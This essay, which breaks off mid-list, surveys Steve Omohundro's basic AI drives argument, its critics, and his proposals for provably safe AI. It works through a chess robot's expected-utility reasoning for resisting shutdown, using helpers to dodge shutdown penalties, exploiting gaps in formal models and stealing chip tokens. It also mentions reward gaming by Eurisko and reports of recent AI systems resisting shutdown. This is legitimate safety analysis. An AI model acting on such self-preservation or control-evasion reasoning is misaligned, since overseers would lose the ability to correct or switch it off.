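# Steve Omohundro from the basic AI drives to provably safe AI

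## The Basic AI Drives and its chess robot

Steve Omohundro is an AI researcher who has made two linked arguments about highly capable machines. In 2007 and 2008, he argued that almost any sufficiently capable system with a goal will protect itself, guard that goal against change and gather resources, unless its designers take specific steps to prevent it. He calls these tendencies the basic AI drives, and his standard example is a chess-playing robot. Since about 2011, he has also argued that people should trust such systems only when a mathematical proof shows that they will stay within set limits.

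Omohundro's interest in proof came first. In *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (2015), he recalls studying in 1977 with John McCarthy, the creator of the programming language Lisp, and doing many projects that involved proving properties of programs. He took degrees in physics and mathematics at Stanford and a doctorate in physics at Berkeley. According to his biography, *Innovative Ideas for a Better World*, he went on to teach computer science at the University of Illinois, design programming languages, work on machine learning and, much later, study generative models at Meta. He has done his safety work at Self-Aware Systems, which Edge's *Steve Omohundro* describes as a think tank with him as president, and at Beneficial AI Research, which he founded and runs.

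In December 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave its annual award to Omohundro and two pioneers of computer ethics, Batya Friedman and the late James Moor. According to the institute's *Future Of Life Award 2024* (2024), they received it for laying the foundations of modern computer ethics and AI safety. The institute has close ties to Omohundro's work, since its co-founder Max Tegmark wrote the main paper on provable safety with him.

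### Two pieces of mathematics

The drives argument rests on the theory of expected utility, which economists use to describe choice under uncertainty. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much an agent prefers it. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

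A rational agent, in this technical sense, picks the action with the highest expected utility. Anger or revenge can therefore be rational if the agent's utility function rewards them.

Omohundro argues that any agent that does not behave this way is open to exploitation, by which he means losing resources and getting nothing in return by its own standards. His example, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute talk he gave in Memphis in March 2008, is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. He says the agent drives in circles and wastes time and energy. Suppose the agent starts in Memphis and will pay $1 for any move to a city it prefers. It pays to go to Chicago, then to New York, then back to Memphis. It is now $3 poorer and in the city where it started, and it would accept the same three trades again.

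No utility function can describe these preferences, because it would need U(Memphis) > U(New York) > U(Chicago) > U(Memphis). The expected utility theorem generalizes the point. As Omohundro states it, an agent that avoids all such losses must behave as if it maximizes expected utility for some utility function and some set of probabilities, which it updates by the standard rule for learning from evidence. The losses must be losses by the agent's own standards, so an agent that enjoyed the driving would not have wasted its $3. On his *Scientific Contributions* page, Omohundro describes his 2007 version of the theorem as relying only on the avoidance of exploitation.

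The second body of mathematics is machine-checked proof, which involves a specification, a proof and a checker. A formal specification states a requirement precisely enough for a machine to use. For a program that sorts lists, the requirement might be that every output is in order and contains exactly the items in the input. A proof is a chain of steps from a description of the program to that requirement, and each step must follow a fixed rule of logic. A proof checker is a small program that tests each step. It does not have to find the proof itself, and a person who trusts the checker need not trust whoever or whatever wrote the proof. People must still write the specification carefully, because if it required only that the output be in order, a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

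Industry has long used formal proof. Omohundro notes that Intel began formally verifying its hardware after a division bug in its Pentium chip cost the company $475 million. "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) does not use formal proof, and its argument relies entirely on expected utility.

### From self-improvement to resources

Omohundro presented the argument at the 2007 Singularity Summit in San Francisco, in a technical paper called *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007). There he derived four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which he posted that November and published in a conference volume in February 2008, is shorter and more intuitive. It is the version people usually cite, and it still circulates, including in a full Polish translation, Omohundro (2024).

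Omohundro defines an AI simply as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting. A sophisticated one can look ahead to the consequences of its actions. He thinks his argument holds whether engineers build the system from neural networks, genetic algorithms or theorem provers, as long as it is powerful enough. He often writes that such systems "want" things, but the argument does not depend on that word, since a procedure that ranks actions by their predicted results would behave the same way.

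Such a system can change its own software or hardware. It has a strong incentive to look for improvements, because a better algorithm only has to be found once and then helps for as long as the system runs. It also has a strong incentive to study itself first, because the effects of a botched change would last too. Omohundro considers two ways of blocking self-modification. Engineers could lock the system out of its own code, but a capable system would treat the lock as a problem to solve, perhaps by finding a flaw in the surrounding software or by persuading an operator to make the change. Or they could build in an aversion to self-modification, but the system could get the same gains by building an improved copy of itself, putting new algorithms in an outside "assistant", or hiring someone to do the work. He concludes that people should accept self-improvement and try to steer it, but his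 examples show only that simple restrictions can be evaded, not that every restriction can be.

If a self-improving system's goals are only implicit in the structure of a complicated program, later modifications may well destroy them. That would be a disaster according to its present goals, so the system has reason to work out what its goals are and write them down explicitly. Real goals also conflict. A robot that plays both chess and checkers must decide how much time to give each, and a utility function settles such trade-offs with numbers.

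Omohundro then argues that the system will move toward rationality in the economist's sense. Any change that takes it further from maximizing expected utility will, by its own estimate, lower its expected utility. This is close to a tautology, and he adds two qualifications. A system with a false picture of the world might change for the better by accident. Rationality also takes computing power, so a system that valued the welfare of others might give up some resources, and therefore some rationality, for their sake. Full rationality requires too much computation in any case, and real systems will approximate it where it matters most. Evolution repairs only weaknesses that some competitor is already exploiting, he argues, whereas a machine that can inspect itself could repair weaknesses before others found them.

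Once the system has an explicit utility function, it will protect that function. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and an arsonist who alters it to love burning them. The altered agent would stop collecting books and start destroying them, so the original agent has a strong reason to prevent the change. It might store copies of its utility function in several places, add error correction, or use cryptography to detect tampering.

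He allows three exceptions. The first is a utility function that refers to itself, such as "the total time during which my utility function is U = 0", which the agent can satisfy only by rewriting it. The second is a system so short of resources that storing the function is a burden, in which case it might delete parts it never expects to use. He credits the third to the researcher Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict might add a term that rewards revenge, even when revenge leaves the agent worse off, and then reveal the change to its opponent. The threat may deter an attack if the opponent believes it. All three exceptions arise because a utility function is a physical thing that takes up space and that others can inspect.

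Omohundro regards the first two as unlikely in practice. The third is harder to dismiss, and he broadens it in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), where he says that a very poor system might accept payment to change its goals and a defeated one might accept new goals to avoid destruction. Whether a system preserves its goals therefore depends partly on its bargaining power.

A related danger is counterfeit utility, often called wireheading after experiments in which rats with wires in the pleasure centers of their brains pressed a lever and ignored food. A chess robot will probably keep a count of its wins in memory, and it could raise that count directly without playing. Whether it does so depends on what its utility function refers to. A robot that wants to win games, and whose model of the world represents games correctly, will predict that tampering with the counter wins nothing,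 but if its goal is to make the counter as large as possible, tampering is its best option. The drive to avoid counterfeits therefore belongs only to systems whose goals concern the world rather than a signal about it. Omohundro says that an evolved chess machine could easily end up with the goal of raising the counter. He also cites Eurisko, a 1976 AI program that scored its own rules by how often they contributed to good results. One rule came to do nothing except find highly rated rules and list itself as having proposed them, and it earned a very high score.

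Most goals give a system reason to protect itself, because a future in which it is off has very low utility. A chess robot that is off, for example, plays no chess. A designer might add a time limit to the goal, but unless the wording is very careful, the robot gains by building helpers that have no limit. It also gains by making copies of itself and placing them far apart. Omohundro thinks the outcome with other agents depends on relative strength. A stronger system may find it worthwhile to strike first, while a weaker one has reason to support institutions that protect the weak.

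The last drive is to acquire resources. Every computation and physical action uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), and having more of them helps with almost any goal. A system can get them through exploration and trade, or through theft, fraud and murder, and a goal concerned only with chess does not favor the first set of methods over the second. Omohundro is more optimistic about the related drive to use resources efficiently, which he expects to produce better algorithms and less waste.

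### The switch-off decision in numbers

Omohundro gives no figures for the chess robot, but simple ones show how the self-protection step works. Suppose a robot's only goal is to win games. It expects 1,000 wins if it stays on and none if someone switches it off now, which has a 10% chance of happening. The robot can eliminate this risk, but the time and effort required would mean 20 fewer wins.

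- Doing nothing yields 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900 expected wins.
- Preventing the switch-off yields 1,000 − 20 = 980 expected wins.

The robot prevents the switch-off only because staying on leads to more wins. Staying on is therefore an instrumental goal, which the robot can pursue without fearing death or being instructed to survive. Prevention is worth up to 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 wins, so the result would hold with moderately different numbers, but it would fail if the chance of a switch-off were below 2%.

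The conclusion that the chess robot will act to prevent a threat depends on three assumptions: its model of the world includes the threat, it has a practical way to prevent it, and it values nothing that weighs against doing so. Changing any one of them can reverse the robot's decision.

| Situation | Do nothing | Prevent switch-off | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 900 | 980 | Prevent |
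| The robot's model leaves out the switch | 1,000 | 980 | Do nothing |
| The robot has no means of prevention | 900 | none | Do nothing |
| Prevention costs 150 wins | 900 | 850 | Do nothing |
| Resisting counts as a loss of 200 wins | 900 | 780 | Do nothing |
| A helper resists instead, for 10 extra wins and no penalty | 900 | 970 | Prevent |

In the second row, the robot's estimate is wrong. Its true prospects are still 900 wins, but it acts on the estimate. Ordinary chess software is in the same situation. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Utrecht University research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects that a chess program's goals have meaning only within the space of moves its designers gave it to search, so it could never find a strategy involving the outside world, however much computing power it had. That seems right for such programs, because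 more computing power would let them search more chess positions, and no chess position contains an off switch. But the objection does not apply to the system Omohundro stipulates, which models the world and its own place in it. It does show that the ability to look ahead is not enough unless the system's model includes the outside world and itself.

Removing the robot's means of preventing shutdown changes its behavior but not its incentive. The robot would still gain up to 100 wins from a way to stay on, so it would have reason to look for one, and the designers would be safe only as long as it failed to find one. Making shutdown harder to prevent has the same weakness.

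The last two rows concern values. A penalty for resisting reverses the decision if it is worth more than 80 wins. A penalty of 200 is more than enough here, but if the robot expected 100,000 wins, a 10% threat would reduce that by 10,000, and the penalty would be too small to stop it resisting. If the penalty covers only what the robot does itself, the robot can also avoid it by having a helper resist. Omohundro describes similar loopholes for time limits and for aversions to self-modification. In another of his examples, designers try to prevent a population explosion by giving each robot a desire to have only one child, but a robot could still build one child that desired many.

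### "Unless explicitly counteracted"

Omohundro calls these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". When he writes in the same abstract that the drives will appear in sufficiently advanced systems "of any design", he means that they appear by default. A designer can still counteract them, for instance by giving a robot values that weigh against harm. The chess robot in the 2013 post kills only because nothing in its utility function gives murder a negative weight.

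The concession also makes the claim harder to test. A machine that lets people switch it off is not a counterexample if its designers worked to make it do so. Systems whose designers took no such steps, or took them and failed, would provide better evidence. The phrase leaves out cases like the second row of the table, where the drive is missing because the system's model never included the threat, not because anyone counteracted it.

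The 2008 paper gives examples in which an obvious attempt to counteract a drive fails, but no theorem about how hard the drives are to counteract. The examples make a reasonable case that careless fixes will fail, but they cannot show that careful ones will. Omohundro wanted careful fixes, and he called for a science of "utility engineering" to design utility functions with the consequences people want. He also called for a "universal constitution" to set out basic rights and how to enforce them among very different kinds of intelligent agents. This second proposal reflects his view that a system's behavior depends on its surroundings as well as its goals. Human societies have laws that encourage people to get resources through trade rather than theft, and he thought machines would need something similar.

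### The 2016 restatement

Eight years later, Omohundro was still meeting resistance to the basic point, and in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) he reduced it to a single sentence: if your goal is to play good chess, and you play none when you are off, then you should try to stay on. He gives sentences of the same form for getting resources, resisting changes to the goal, making copies and improving algorithms. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the idea, but that audience members had stood up "red in the face" to tell him that economics does not describe intelligence.

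One frequent charge was anthropomorphism, the mistake of reading human traits into machines. Omohundro replies that the logic applies to anything that is trying to accomplish something, including committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria as well as biological minds. Evolution makes the drive to reproduce especially easy to understand, but in his view the drives are not limited to things that evolved. This is a good answer to the charge as stated, since nothing in the 900-against-980 comparison comes from human psychology. But bacteria are poor evidence for what a machine that didn't evolve would do, because they protect themselves as a result of natural selection, not because they compare futures. The one-sentence form of the argument is also conditional. It describes what follows if a system pursues a goal in the world, but doesn't establish which machines do. Much of the later dispute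 concerns that condition, including the argument over the philosopher Nick Bostrom's more general thesis of instrumental convergence.

Omohundro called for a rigorous science of goal-driven systems and an engineering discipline for designing safe goals, not an end to building autonomous systems. He had seen no evidence that giving machines goals in line with human values is extremely hard, though he warned that simple proposals tend to create complicated incentives that bring back the same behavior in another form. In a post on formal methods the year before, he had set a stricter condition for using the results. He wrote that an AI that learned human morality by trial and reward might well be safe, but he could not see how anyone would become sure enough of that to deploy it responsibly.

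## How others extended and disputed the drives argument

### From drives to instrumental reasons

Most later writers discuss Omohundro's argument in the form the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom observed that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals (goals it seeks for their own sake) in a wide range of situations. He concluded that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things, and he called this the instrumental convergence thesis. Most of the five things he listed match entries on Omohundro's list.

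| Omohundro, 2008 | Bostrom, 2012 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement and rationality | Cognitive enhancement | An agent may have little reason to remove every inconsistency |
| Protecting the utility function | Goal-content integrity | More basic than survival for software that can copy itself |
| Avoiding counterfeit utility | No separate entry | Dropped from the list |
| Self-protection | Self-preservation | Little change |
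| Acquiring resources and using them efficiently | Resource acquisition and technological perfection | Better technology has its own entry |

Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that a person feels and sometimes resists. He notes that nobody would say people have a drive to file their tax returns, although filing keeps them out of trouble and so helps with most of what they want. A chess robot has the same kind of reason to stay switched on. Bostrom's wording also separated what would be useful to an agent from what the agent will probably do. Omohundro's drives are tendencies in behavior, whereas Bostrom infers the likely behavior from what would be useful. Much of the recent criticism concerns that inference.

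Some of his additions make the thesis more flexible. An agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, because nobody would otherwise make deals with it. Other additions make the thesis more worrying. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but a maximizer with no better use for the resources would keep checking.

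Bostrom pairs the convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, a very intelligent machine would not necessarily come to want good things and therefore use its resources well. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which could serve a goal as odd as counting grains of sand. Even if every fully rational being would act on certain moral facts, a machine might plan superbly without being rational in that fuller sense. A machine that could have nearly any goal would be hard to predict, but the convergence thesis makes it somewhat more predictable by identifying steps that would help with most goals. The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't show which ones engineers are likely to build.

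### A model of resources

Omohundro and Bostrom made their case in words. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put the part about resources into a mathematical model. Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step an agent divides its resources among the regions, and its options in a region depend on the resources it assigns there. An action can change the region's state, use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it gives to the final state of each region:

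U(final state) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent chooses the feasible sequence of actions that makes this sum largest. It is indifferent to any region whose states all have the same utility.

The main theorem covers an agent that is indifferent to a region and can extract resources from it without a lasting net loss, as solar panels eventually recover the energy used to make them. If those resources would let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from the region. An agent that cares somewhat about the region will do the same if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's state could change its utility. For example, say the agent can reach a utility of 100 elsewhere without the extra resources and 130 with them. If the region's state can change the agent's utility by at most 20, the agent takes the resources. If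 it can change that utility by as much as 40, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent may or may not leave the region alone.

A toy example shows why an agent that cares about a region may not protect it. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent's utility is the number of ones, weighted by region. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a zero into a one. If it gives a region no weight, and enough zeros remain elsewhere, it burns all or all but one of that region's bits. If it gives the region some weight, it still converts or burns the zeros until at most one is left. In either case, inhabitants who wanted some other pattern would be unlikely to keep it.

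Benson-Tilsen and Soares call their theorems mathematically easy and expect readers who already accept Omohundro's argument to find them trivial. The results follow mostly from the model's assumptions. The agent knows how every action will turn out and can always find the best plan, and regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. The agent also stands outside its universe, so the model can represent the agent's destruction only crudely, and other agents appear only as predictable parts of a region. The theorems therefore support the agent's drive to acquire resources much better than its drives to protect itself and its goals.

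Benson-Tilsen and Soares also consider whether the real world meets the conditions. They respond to the physicist Frank Tipler, who had suggested that powerful machines would leave people alone because resources are so abundant. They argue that an agent able to use both space and Earth will use both, unless taking Earth's resources uses up more than it yields. They doubt that it would, since a square meter of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, another 100 million joules in plants and other biomass.

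### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked how often, across many possible goals, an agent does best by keeping its options open. They used Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards. An agent moves among a finite set of states, and each action determines the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns each state a number, and a discount rate determines how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward.

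They define a state's power as the average, over a range of reward functions, of the highest total reward the agent could get from there. They exclude the reward for the current state and rescale the total so that it stays finite. To define "most" reward functions, they take one reward function and consider every way of reassigning its numbers to the states. An action tends to be optimal if it is optimal for at least as many of these reassignments as the alternative.

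For example, an agent might have to end up permanently in one of three states (switched off, in room A or in room B), with only its long-run reward mattering. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Being off has the highest reward in two of them and one of the rooms has it in the other four, so staying on is best twice as often as shutting down. With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, being off would be best in only one arrangement in 100.

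The theorems extend this counting to more complicated environments, as long as the options after one choice contain a copy of the options after the other. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, losing to a ghost leads to a single final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favor not dying immediately, even though most look nothing like the game's real score. The link with power is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which the action leading to more power is optimal with a probability of only one third, because it is a detour for most goals.

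This result does not by itself describe trained AI systems. Training rarely finds an optimal policy, and in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of its environment, a case the theorems do not cover. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both points and say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Designers also choose rewards deliberately, and could try to choose one of the two arrangements in six that favor switching off. A system also may not pursue the reward its designers used in training. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests.

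Thorstad also shows that the count depends heavily on how a modeler divides the world into states. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with a huge closed network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep forever. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most rearrangements favor entering it. One could answer that a sophisticated agent would regard all those states as much the same, but that would make the number of states a poor guide to what an agent will do, which also weakens the case for expecting it to avoid shutdown. Omohundro's own argument avoids this problem because it starts from one particular goal and doesn't depend on counting goals.

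### Which systems have such goals?

In the Responsible Intelligent Systems post, Jan Broersen considered the reply to his chess program objection that designers could widen the search beyond chess moves, and answered that it begs the question. If people teach chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill combatants, he wrote, they should not be surprised when it kills its opponent. Broersen thereby concedes that a system able to plan over actions in the world could find the harmful strategies, which is the conditional claim Omohundro needs. But he doubted that anyone could define a search space as general as human thought. Developers have since built agents that write and run code, send messages and use websites, without first defining any such space.

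Mark Waser accepted more of Omohundro's reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion. In 2008, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares report, he called ethics "an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior", a state that intelligent systems tend to settle into. On this view, cooperation and trade should also be instrumental goals because they help with most goals. In the Benson-Tilsen and Soares model, however, an agent trades only as long as it gains more by trading than by using force. Waser may therefore be right about machines that need people's cooperation but wrong about a machine that could easily take what it wanted. Such a machine would have to be much stronger than humanity as a whole and not value fair dealing for its own sake.

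A more technical objection is that a machine can avoid exploitation without having goals in the world. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh point out in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014) that any sequence of decisions maximizes some utility function. A machine with consistent preferences could give the highest utility to obeying its operator's latest instruction, including an instruction to switch off. The expected utility theorem alone therefore gives no reason to expect a machine to resist shutdown.

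An exploitable agent may also never be exploited. Bostrom notes that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little if it never meets a clever bookmaker or refuses to bet. Armstrong and colleagues add that people buy pointless extended warranties but don't keep losing money to the same trick. They also think an agent might see becoming a strict utility maximizer as dangerous, because it could permanently lose any values it had failed to include in its utility function. The pressure to become consistent would be strongest in a competitive environment.

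Omohundro's argument can be made without the theorem. A system that plans by working backward from a desired result may include staying on among the steps in its plan, even if its preferences don't all fit a single utility function. People have obvious reasons to build such systems. But this version of the argument depends on what engineers build and what training produces, rather than on a theorem about rational agents in general.

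### From useful to pursued

Even a system with goals in the world may not pursue everything that would be useful to it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow remarks that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but that he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because it would take time and he might fail. Thorstad observes that money would be useful to him too, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. He distinguishes three claims: that power is useful, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently, which is the claim that arguments for catastrophe need.

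Omohundro can accept the bank example, since Thorstad's scruples are values that weigh against robbery, and a machine might lack them. The two disagree about how likely that is. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. The answer is good evidence that the model could recognize what was wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence about how a more capable system would act when pursuing a goal.

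Gallow tests the convergence thesis by assuming that nobody knows anything about a superintelligence's desires and treating them as randomly drawn. Given any two options, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either. Given three or more, it can be more likely to choose some than others, and he finds three biases: toward acts that leave less to chance, toward keeping one's present desires, and toward choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. The biases are also limited, since in a one-off decision among three acts, the agent has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one.

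The equal odds between any two plans can mislead, however. Suppose a machine has ten complete plans, nine of which begin by gathering resources. If random desires are equally likely to favor each plan, the best plan will begin that way nine times out of ten. The bias Gallow describes toward having more choices later captures part of this, but he denies that it amounts to a bias toward power or survival, although they may overlap in particular decisions. How often they do depends on the decisions that real systems face. Gallow concludes that the dangers of AI call for less speculation and more empirical work.

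In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024) argues that Bostrom's reasoning about usefulness needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. He examines two accounts, one based on probability and the other on fit, and argues that neither supports the worrying conclusions.

Gallow accepts that agents tend to preserve their desires, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires them to. In an example that a critic simplified from one in the paper, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she leaves the wall unfinished on the second day. On their account, she never fails to take the means to a goal she has, because by then she no longer has the goal. The critic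 replies, in an online discussion of the paper, that she makes her mistake earlier, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and must keep the goal to get one.

The two sides disagree about how an agent should evaluate its future. Let V₀ be the agent's current goal, Vₜ its goal at time t, and sₜ the state of the world at time t.

- An agent that maximizes the sum of V₀(sₜ) judges every future by its present goal, so it has reason to protect that goal.
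- An agent that maximizes the sum of Vₜ(sₜ) judges each moment by the goal it will have then, so it would do best to adopt a goal that is very easy to satisfy.

Omohundro's book lover has reason to resist the arsonist only because it judges the future by its present love of books. In the discussion of the paper, a co-author agreed that an AI might preserve its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality alone. It is therefore still reasonable to expect systems that judge the future by their present goals to protect those goals, but some capable systems may not judge it that way.

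### The argument as a prediction

Armstrong and colleagues assessed the 2008 paper alongside four other famous predictions about AI. They divided its argument into a weak claim, that AI systems of a generic design could develop the drives, and a strong claim, that they very probably would. They judged the weak claim "nearly certainly true" but said the strong claim needs further assumptions. Many people make little effort to become more rational and turn down powerful careers, so Omohundro must assume either that machines will have different motives from such people or that these people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. He must also assume machines will pursue the drives strongly enough to sacrifice other things. Armstrong and colleagues still found the argument useful as a simplified model, like supply and demand curves in economics. Designers can use it as a baseline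 and explain why their own system would behave differently.

Some AI systems of 2025 and 2026 have resisted shutdown or evaded restrictions, as the drives argument predicts, but they have not done so consistently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that much more evidence is needed to show that shutting down AI systems will be catastrophically difficult.

Resistance to shutdown also has several possible explanations, each with different predictions. If a system resists because staying on helps it finish a task, it should stop resisting once the task is complete. If it is imitating human writing, which is full of people and fictional machines fighting to survive, it should resist most in situations that resemble those stories, even when staying on doesn't help with the task. If it has conflicting instructions to finish its work and to allow a shutdown, it should comply once the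 operator makes clear which comes first. Only the first explanation, instrumental reasoning, would directly confirm Omohundro's account, although a system that resisted out of imitation could do just as much harm.

Counting incidents cannot settle which explanation is right. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) studies language models whose training rewards answers that a program can check, and scores their written responses for signs of instrumental reasoning. These scores can show how often such signs appear, but a model copying a familiar story could also score high.

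Omohundro limited his claim to sufficiently powerful systems, so good behavior by weaker ones is poor evidence against it. This limit also makes the claim hard to refute, because a defender can always say that a well-behaved system is not yet powerful enough.

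## The proposal to make AI safe by mathematical proof

Omohundro's remedy for the drives began as a list of limits that a program should provably obey, which he put on slides in 2011. He developed the idea in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013), which the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* published in 2014. The publisher promoted the article with a press release about chess robots and judgment day. According to Omohundro's *Autonomous Systems Paper and Media Interest* (2014), it was the journal's most downloaded paper by April 2014, though most of the press coverage was about the danger rather than the remedy.

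### Limits for early systems

The slides list five properties that designers should prove:

- The program runs only on specified hardware.
- It uses only specified resources.
- It shuts down reliably in specified conditions.
- It improves itself only in specified ways.
- Any computation it starts also keeps to these limits.

The limits on hardware and resources would stop the chess robot from copying itself to other machines or taking over more computing power. Reliable shutdown would leave it no way to stay on. The limit on self-improvement would let it adopt a faster search algorithm but would block any change that removed the other limits. The last property would stop a robot that is penalized for resisting shutdown from starting a helper program to resist for it. But this property covers only computations, so the robot could still try to persuade a person to help.

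Engineers prove such limits by building a formal model of the hardware and programming environment, then showing that no run of the program within the model breaks the limits. In *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, Omohundro (2013) expected these limits to counteract the drives largely by making it impossible for the system to gain resources. As a fallback, the system could shut itself down whenever conditions around it went outside a narrow range. In principle the proof works for any utility function, so designers could limit a system without first working out how to give it good goals.

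### Building safe systems in stages

Building limited systems does not stop other people from building unlimited ones. Omohundro thought that designing the defenses, and the rules for stronger machines, would probably require powerful AI. *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (Omohundro, 2013) compares this problem to building a stone arch, which is stable only when complete. Ancient builders supported the stones with a wooden form and removed it at the end.

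In his strategy, provably limited AI systems serve as the wooden form. The first, called S₁ in the 2011 slides, runs on ordinary hardware. People use it to design hardware that is easier to model formally, to study human values and forms of government, and to plan a "global immune system" against harmful machines. They also use it to design S₂, which has fewer limits but stronger proofs of safety. They then use S₂ to help design S₃, and so on.

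The immune system would have to find dangerous machines early, preferably before anyone deployed them. Omohundro accepted that this pointed toward pervasive surveillance. He suggested that intelligent systems might make this surveillance less intrusive by detecting only precisely specified dangerous behavior and provably keeping everything else private.

A proof checker will reject a faulty proof that S₁ writes about S₂, but it won't catch a faulty model of human values, which may become part of the specification that S₂ is proved to meet. The strategy also requires S₁ to be simple enough for people to prove its limits and capable enough to help with work they could not do alone, and nothing guarantees that such a system exists.

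### Omohundro's early cautions

Omohundro warned in 2013 that "theorems are only as good as the models they are based on". A system with a reason to break its limits would look for situations that the model describes wrongly. He cited an attack on virtual machines, simulated computers that share one physical computer but should be isolated from each other. Researchers used one virtual machine to extract a secret key from another by studying traces in a small memory that both used. The formal separation between the machines did not cover that memory.

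His other example comes from Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system. Thompson described how to alter a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, so that it would add a secret entrance to Unix and pass the alteration on to new copies of itself. The entrance would still be there even if someone proved the source code of both programs correct. Omohundro concluded that engineers must establish trust at every level of a system, starting from a proof checker short enough for people to inspect.

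A proof can only limit the probability that a physical system fails. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, for example. Redundancy reduces the risk. The early Univac I computer did every calculation on two arithmetic units and compared the results. If each unit made an error once in a million operations, and the errors were independent, both would go wrong together only once in a trillion. That figure would no longer hold if an adversary could disturb both units at once, and Omohundro expected hostile systems to attempt such attacks.

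He therefore thought that a system should also "want" to obey its limits. A proof alone would not change the chess robot's incentive to stay on, so even if the proof works for any utility function, the system's safety in practice still depends partly on which one it has. The proof would still be needed, because a system that wanted to obey might fail to find actions that comply, or might understand the limits differently from its designers.

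### The 2023 architecture

A decade later, Omohundro focused less on the AI itself and more on the devices through which it could act. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) assumes that some AI systems will be hostile or have hostile owners. It argues that a computation endangers people only when it leads to harmful actions in the world, so equipment that could carry out such actions should require a proof first. This version does not rely on the AI wanting to obey, because a proof's validity does not depend on who wrote it.

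| Term | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Provably compliant system | Hardware, software or a social arrangement that provably meets a formal specification | A voting system that provably counts each valid vote once |
| Proof-carrying code | Software that contains a proof that running it meets a specification | A sorting program that comes with a proof that it sorts |
| Provable contract | A rule that secure hardware enforces by checking compliance before an action | A drone may take off only with a proof that its route avoids an airport |
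| Provably compliant hardware | A physical device that operates under a provable contract | The drone |
| Provable meta-contract | A rule about how people may create or change contracts | Changing the no-fly area requires a specified vote |

A provable contract is meant to make a breach impossible, whereas a legal contract works largely because a court can punish anyone who breaks it. George Necula introduced proof-carrying code in the late 1990s to prove fairly basic properties of programs, and Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend it to almost everything that powerful computers run.

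They propose three steps. First, people use AI to discover knowledge and algorithms. Next, people use AI to turn the results into proof-carrying code. Finally, industry adopts a global standard under which powerful hardware runs only code that comes with a proof that it meets a specification suited to the risk. They would apply the standard first to nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then to the chips that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and their supply chains. They compare the standard to drug regulation, except that the chips would enforce it.

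Some of the devices they propose are hardware versions of the 2011 limits. Code could have an expiry date or run only in certain places. A chip could need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, which a regulator would issue to approved projects and could withhold in an emergency. Because the chip would shut down without new tokens, the chess robot would gain nothing by disabling an off switch, but it would have a new reason to steal tokens.

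Chips that accept only proven code would not allow the first step, training a neural network, because training involves running the network many times before anyone has proved anything about it. One solution would be to prove something about the training program instead, for instance that the network can't affect anything outside the training run.

### Writing the code and finding the proof

Producing proof-carrying code involves four tasks:

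1. Discover the necessary algorithms and knowledge.
2. Write the specification.
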